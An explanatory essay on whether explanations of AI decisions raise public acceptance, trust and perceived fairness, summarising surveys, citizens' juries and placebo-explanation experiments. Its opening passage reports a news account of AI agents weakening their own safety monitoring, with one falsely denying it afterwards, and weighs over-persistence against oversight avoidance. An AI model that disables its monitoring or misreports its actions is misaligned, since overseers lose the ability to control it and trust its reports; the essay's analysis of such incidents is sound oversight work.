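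ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed two cases on 20 October in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be harmless over-persistence in completing a task, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

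Outsiders could still attribute the actions to OpenAI's agents, because that requires a record of what happened, not an explanation of why. The false denial also shows why investigators need records that the agent can't alter, since someone who had only the agent's own explanation would have concluded that nothing had happened.

Predicting the next case is harder, because the possible causes would lead to different behaviour. If the agents were over-persistent, they should weaken monitoring mainly when it obstructs their task. If they were trying to avoid oversight, they might also weaken it when it doesn't. Controlled tests could compare the two situations, although agents that recognise a test might behave differently. In the meantime, a developer can remove agents' permission to change the monitoring, which reduces the risk under either explanation.

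## What surveys and experiments show about public acceptance

Companies and governments often hope that explanations will make people more willing to accept decisions made with AI. But acceptance can mean several things, and researchers often measure one and draw conclusions about another. A loan applicant may say that explanations matter, trust the lender's model to estimate risk well, consider a refusal fair, or choose not to contest it. An applicant may do one of these without the others. For example, someone who urgently needs money may use a lender whose model they distrust, and someone who believes the model is accurate may still think it is unfair.

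### How much people say explanations matter

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 non-experts in the US and UK. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was that an AI be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", in 20 uses. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AIs that made decisions and AIs that only recommended them. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or when the AI was distributing something scarce, such as vaccines.

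These questions didn't ask people to give anything up, but two further studies did. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. Both the 112 people in the first study and a representative sample of 1,344 Americans in the second leaned towards accuracy, especially when the stakes were high. But the average in the larger study was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so the preference was small compared with how much opinions varied. The instructions also described accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which Nussberger and colleagues think may have made it more attractive.

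Two citizens' juries gave people more time to consider the same choice. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe how 36 members of the public in Manchester and Coventry spent five days in February 2019 hearing expert witnesses and discussing four scenarios. For each one, the jurors chose between three systems:

| Preferred system | Diagnosing strokes | Matching donor kidneys | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
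|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than a human expert, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than an expert, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the health scenarios, jurors overwhelmingly chose the most accurate system. One juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where people need to know that they won but not the order in which the balls came up. Jurors who favoured explanations said that people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and that explanations would help humans find and correct bias. Learning from an explanation is probably more useful to a rejected job candidate, who will apply elsewhere, than to a stroke patient. The recruitment results are the least certain, because 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle option, while the Manchester jurors split evenly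 between all three.

The criminal justice votes seem to conflict with Nussberger and colleagues' finding that people prefer accuracy most when the stakes are high, but the slider studies didn't cover criminal justice. They covered vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights. People may want a court to explain its decisions for different kinds of reasons than they want a hospital to be accurate, even if both decisions are equally serious.

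Both studies also told people that explanations reduce accuracy. The juries' organisers chose the accuracy levels to make the options clearly different, not to match real systems. The real loss can be much smaller, as it was in the FICO credit contest. Nussberger and colleagues describe a dispute over Covid-19 vaccines in which officials blamed a "very complex algorithm" for putting administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The algorithm was a fairly simple formula written by hand. People who accept unexplained systems for the sake of accuracy may therefore sometimes get no extra accuracy.

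### Whether explanations raise trust

On average, people trust AI systems somewhat more when the systems are more explainable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Explainability therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust, though Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate.

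The results also differed considerably between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Based on their figures, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.38. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a particular explanation will affect a particular group of users.

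Narrower reviews also found mixed results. Of the ten studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, five reported that explanations increased trust, two found both increases and decreases, two found no effect, and one reached no conclusion. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers 20 papers on explainability, five of them about conversational AI. Some found that explanations increased trust, particularly when heatmaps helped people with complex visual tasks. Others found that explanations slowed people down or demanded more mental effort, and some found no gain in trust.

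Explanations may affect trust most when people get bad news. In an experiment by René Kizilcec, summarised by the marketing publication WARC, 103 students received a grade that an algorithm had calculated by adjusting their classmates' marks for bias. Among students whose grade was lower than they expected, those who got an explanation of the calculation trusted it more. But those who also saw the raw marks trusted it no more than students who had received little information.

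Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* used two government scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, and found that explanations made the decision-making seem more trustworthy. FORRT's replication database lists a 2025 repeat of the study that confirmed this result. Unlike the original, the repeat also found that the algorithm's accessibility mattered.

Explanations can lead people to trust an AI system too much. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) asked people who score sleep recordings how much they trusted an AI that marks brief awakenings. Their average rating was 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them, higher than the 8.4 they gave their own scoring. The study concludes that the ratings and comments strongly indicate misplaced trust.

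### Placebo explanations

Researchers can test whether people respond to the content of an explanation by giving some of them an explanation with no content. The idea comes from a psychology experiment at a library copy machine. When a researcher asked to go first with a few pages and gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which gave people no new information, 93% agreed. When the researcher gave a real reason, being in a rush, 94% agreed.

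In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested how placebo explanations affect trust in a simulated nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used the app to plan meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. A second saw placebo explanations, such as that the app needed some details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third was told that the app used those details to calculate calorie and nutritional needs, and was shown how certain the app was of each recommendation.

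| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The placebo influenced people's trust and choices about as much as the real explanation did, and slightly more people felt they understood the app after reading the placebo. With ten people per group, these small differences aren't meaningful, but the gap between no explanation and either kind is large. However, the placebo also told people that they would get the best result with the recommended meal, and some of those who chose the salad gave that as their reason. Part of the effect may therefore come from this promise rather than from simply being given an explanation.

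*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports compatible results from two larger experiments, the second with 1,005 people. Explanations in any form increased citizens' trust in the system and their trust-related behaviour. The researchers suggest that people may respond to a government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

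Bad explanations can also reduce trust in an AI system. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (*My, my, how can I resist you?*) asked people to judge whether a Eurovision entry had been a winner or a loser. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but didn't reflect how it worked. In an image classification experiment, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, 2019) found that people significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

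These results may differ because people could check some explanations but not others. Most people have an opinion about a song or can see that a highlighted part of a photograph is irrelevant, but Eiband and colleagues' participants couldn't check the app's calculations. If this is right, empty explanations are most persuasive where users know least, as in most credit decisions. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving the same empty explanation to experts and novices.

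### Whether people think the decision is fair

Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) compared styles of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals, similar cases, and statistics about people in the same categories) in scenarios such as loan applications and insurance quotes. The style mattered mainly when the same person saw several of them. When people saw only one style, differences between the scenarios outweighed any effect of the explanation. A real applicant normally gets one explanation, so the second result probably better predicts how applicants would react.

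Jonathan Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested four styles of explanation with more than 160 online workers, using a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants considered some styles inherently less fair than others. Different styles also exposed different problems, since an explanation of how the model treats everyone may not show that it treats two similar people inconsistently. A lower fairness rating can therefore mean that an explanation worked by revealing that the model is unfair.

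For government algorithms, people seem to want a whole procedure that includes an explanation. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, participants judged proposals that varied in several respects at once. Support rose when people affected by a decision would receive notice, an explanation and a hearing, and when a human stayed involved. An explanation without a hearing might therefore gain less support than these results suggest. The policy area most influenced whether participants judged a proposal fair and acceptable, while accuracy most influenced whether they judged it efficient.

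### What people do when something is at stake

*Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026), the largest recent survey experiment, surveyed representative samples in France, Germany and Italy about six systems in areas such as finance, health and employment. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description modestly increased people's stated willingness to delegate decisions to the system, though the experiment did not test what they would do in practice. The increase came mainly from more positive attitudes and less from changes in beliefs about the system, and privacy concerns remained.

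Financial incentives can lead people to avoid explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override the most profitable recommendation. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip explanations than participants with neutral pay, according to a summary by Harvard D3. The gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information, so they were not avoiding extra reading in general.

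Chan's participants also undervalued helpful explanations. In a second experiment without the fairness dilemma, explanations improved decisions by complementing what participants already knew, but participants did not anticipate this. Demand for explanations is therefore a poor measure of their value, because people in surveys say they want explanations they may never use and people making real decisions turn down useful ones.

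Some explanations improve how people use AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered questions together with AI. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching, a measure of how well people decided when to go with the AI, by 12%. The AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched. The study covered single answers, so it doesn't show whether people would let an agent carry out a long series of actions after reading its reasons.

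### Being able to predict a system and trusting it

If people accept systems because they can predict them, those who predict better should trust them more. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) tested this with 200 online workers. Participants first saw how a system classified the mood of short restaurant reviews, then predicted its output for new sentences. Some saw heatmaps or bar charts of how much each word counted, and others saw no explanation. For some groups, the researchers made the system partly random. Afterwards, participants rated how predictable they found the system and how much they trusted it.

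People who felt they could predict the system tended to trust it (correlation 0.56), but feeling able to predict it was almost unrelated to predicting it correctly (correlation 0.05). After adjusting for other factors, Schuff and colleagues found that people who felt more able to predict the system were somewhat more accurate, while people who trusted it more were less accurate. Randomness made people's predictions clearly worse but did not significantly change how predictable the system seemed or how much people trusted it.

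The form of the explanation affected people's feelings about the system but not their accuracy. Heatmaps made the system seem more predictable than bar charts did, although both contained the same information. Heatmaps also led to less trust than either bar charts or no explanation, so changes that make a system seem more predictable don't always increase trust in it. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people overestimated their ability to predict the system because they could judge the mood of the sentences themselves. This resembles the illusion of understanding that Chromik and colleagues found with loans.

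*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, by Cheng, Wang and colleagues, found that interactive explanations of a university admissions algorithm improved people's comprehension of it but not their trust in it. In the apartment experiments, people predicted the outputs of the clear two-feature model best but followed it no more closely than the other models.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) gives some support to the view that an explanation's content affects trust. It measured trust by whether people relied on the AI, rather than by asking them. Counterfactual explanations that gave a range of values increased reliance compared with no explanation, while those that gave a single value had no significant effect. The increase disappeared when the researchers hid key features from participants. If any explanation were enough, a single value should have worked too,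 and hiding features should have mattered less. But the study had no placebo group, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the content.

These experiments suggest that people's trust in a system depends more on whether they feel they understand it than on whether they can predict its outputs. They also suggest that an explanation can give people that feeling without making them able to predict the outputs. A firmer answer would need an experiment that gives people real explanations, placebo explanations or none, tests their predictions, and then lets them decide whether to follow the system when they have something at stake.

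### Why empty reassurance is costly

A placebo explanation, meaning an empty one, can improve decisions by accident. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time alone. If the explanation persuades them to follow an AI that is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises by 20 percentage points. If the AI is right only 50% of the time, their accuracy falls by 20 points. The same explanation could accompany either system, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. A good explanation would make people trust the first system more and the second less.

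People may also check an AI's output less when they trust it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, people could consult the AI's explanation and the evidence. Those who trusted the AI more used its explanation somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less often (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations don't show whether trust or checking came first, but they suggest that an uninformative explanation that raises trust could lead people to miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

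A loan applicant who is satisfied with an empty reason for a refusal loses a chance to object, because they have no motive to contest a mistake. The company would then receive fewer complaints, and a regulator that counted complaints might conclude that the system had improved. Satisfaction surveys have the same weakness, because Hase and Bansal's students also gave good ratings to explanations that didn't help them.

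Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation. A regulator could ask a lender to make both comparisons before accepting customer satisfaction as evidence that its explanations are good. If customers were equally satisfied with a placebo such as "the algorithm took your details into account", their satisfaction would not show whether the lender's reasons were good.
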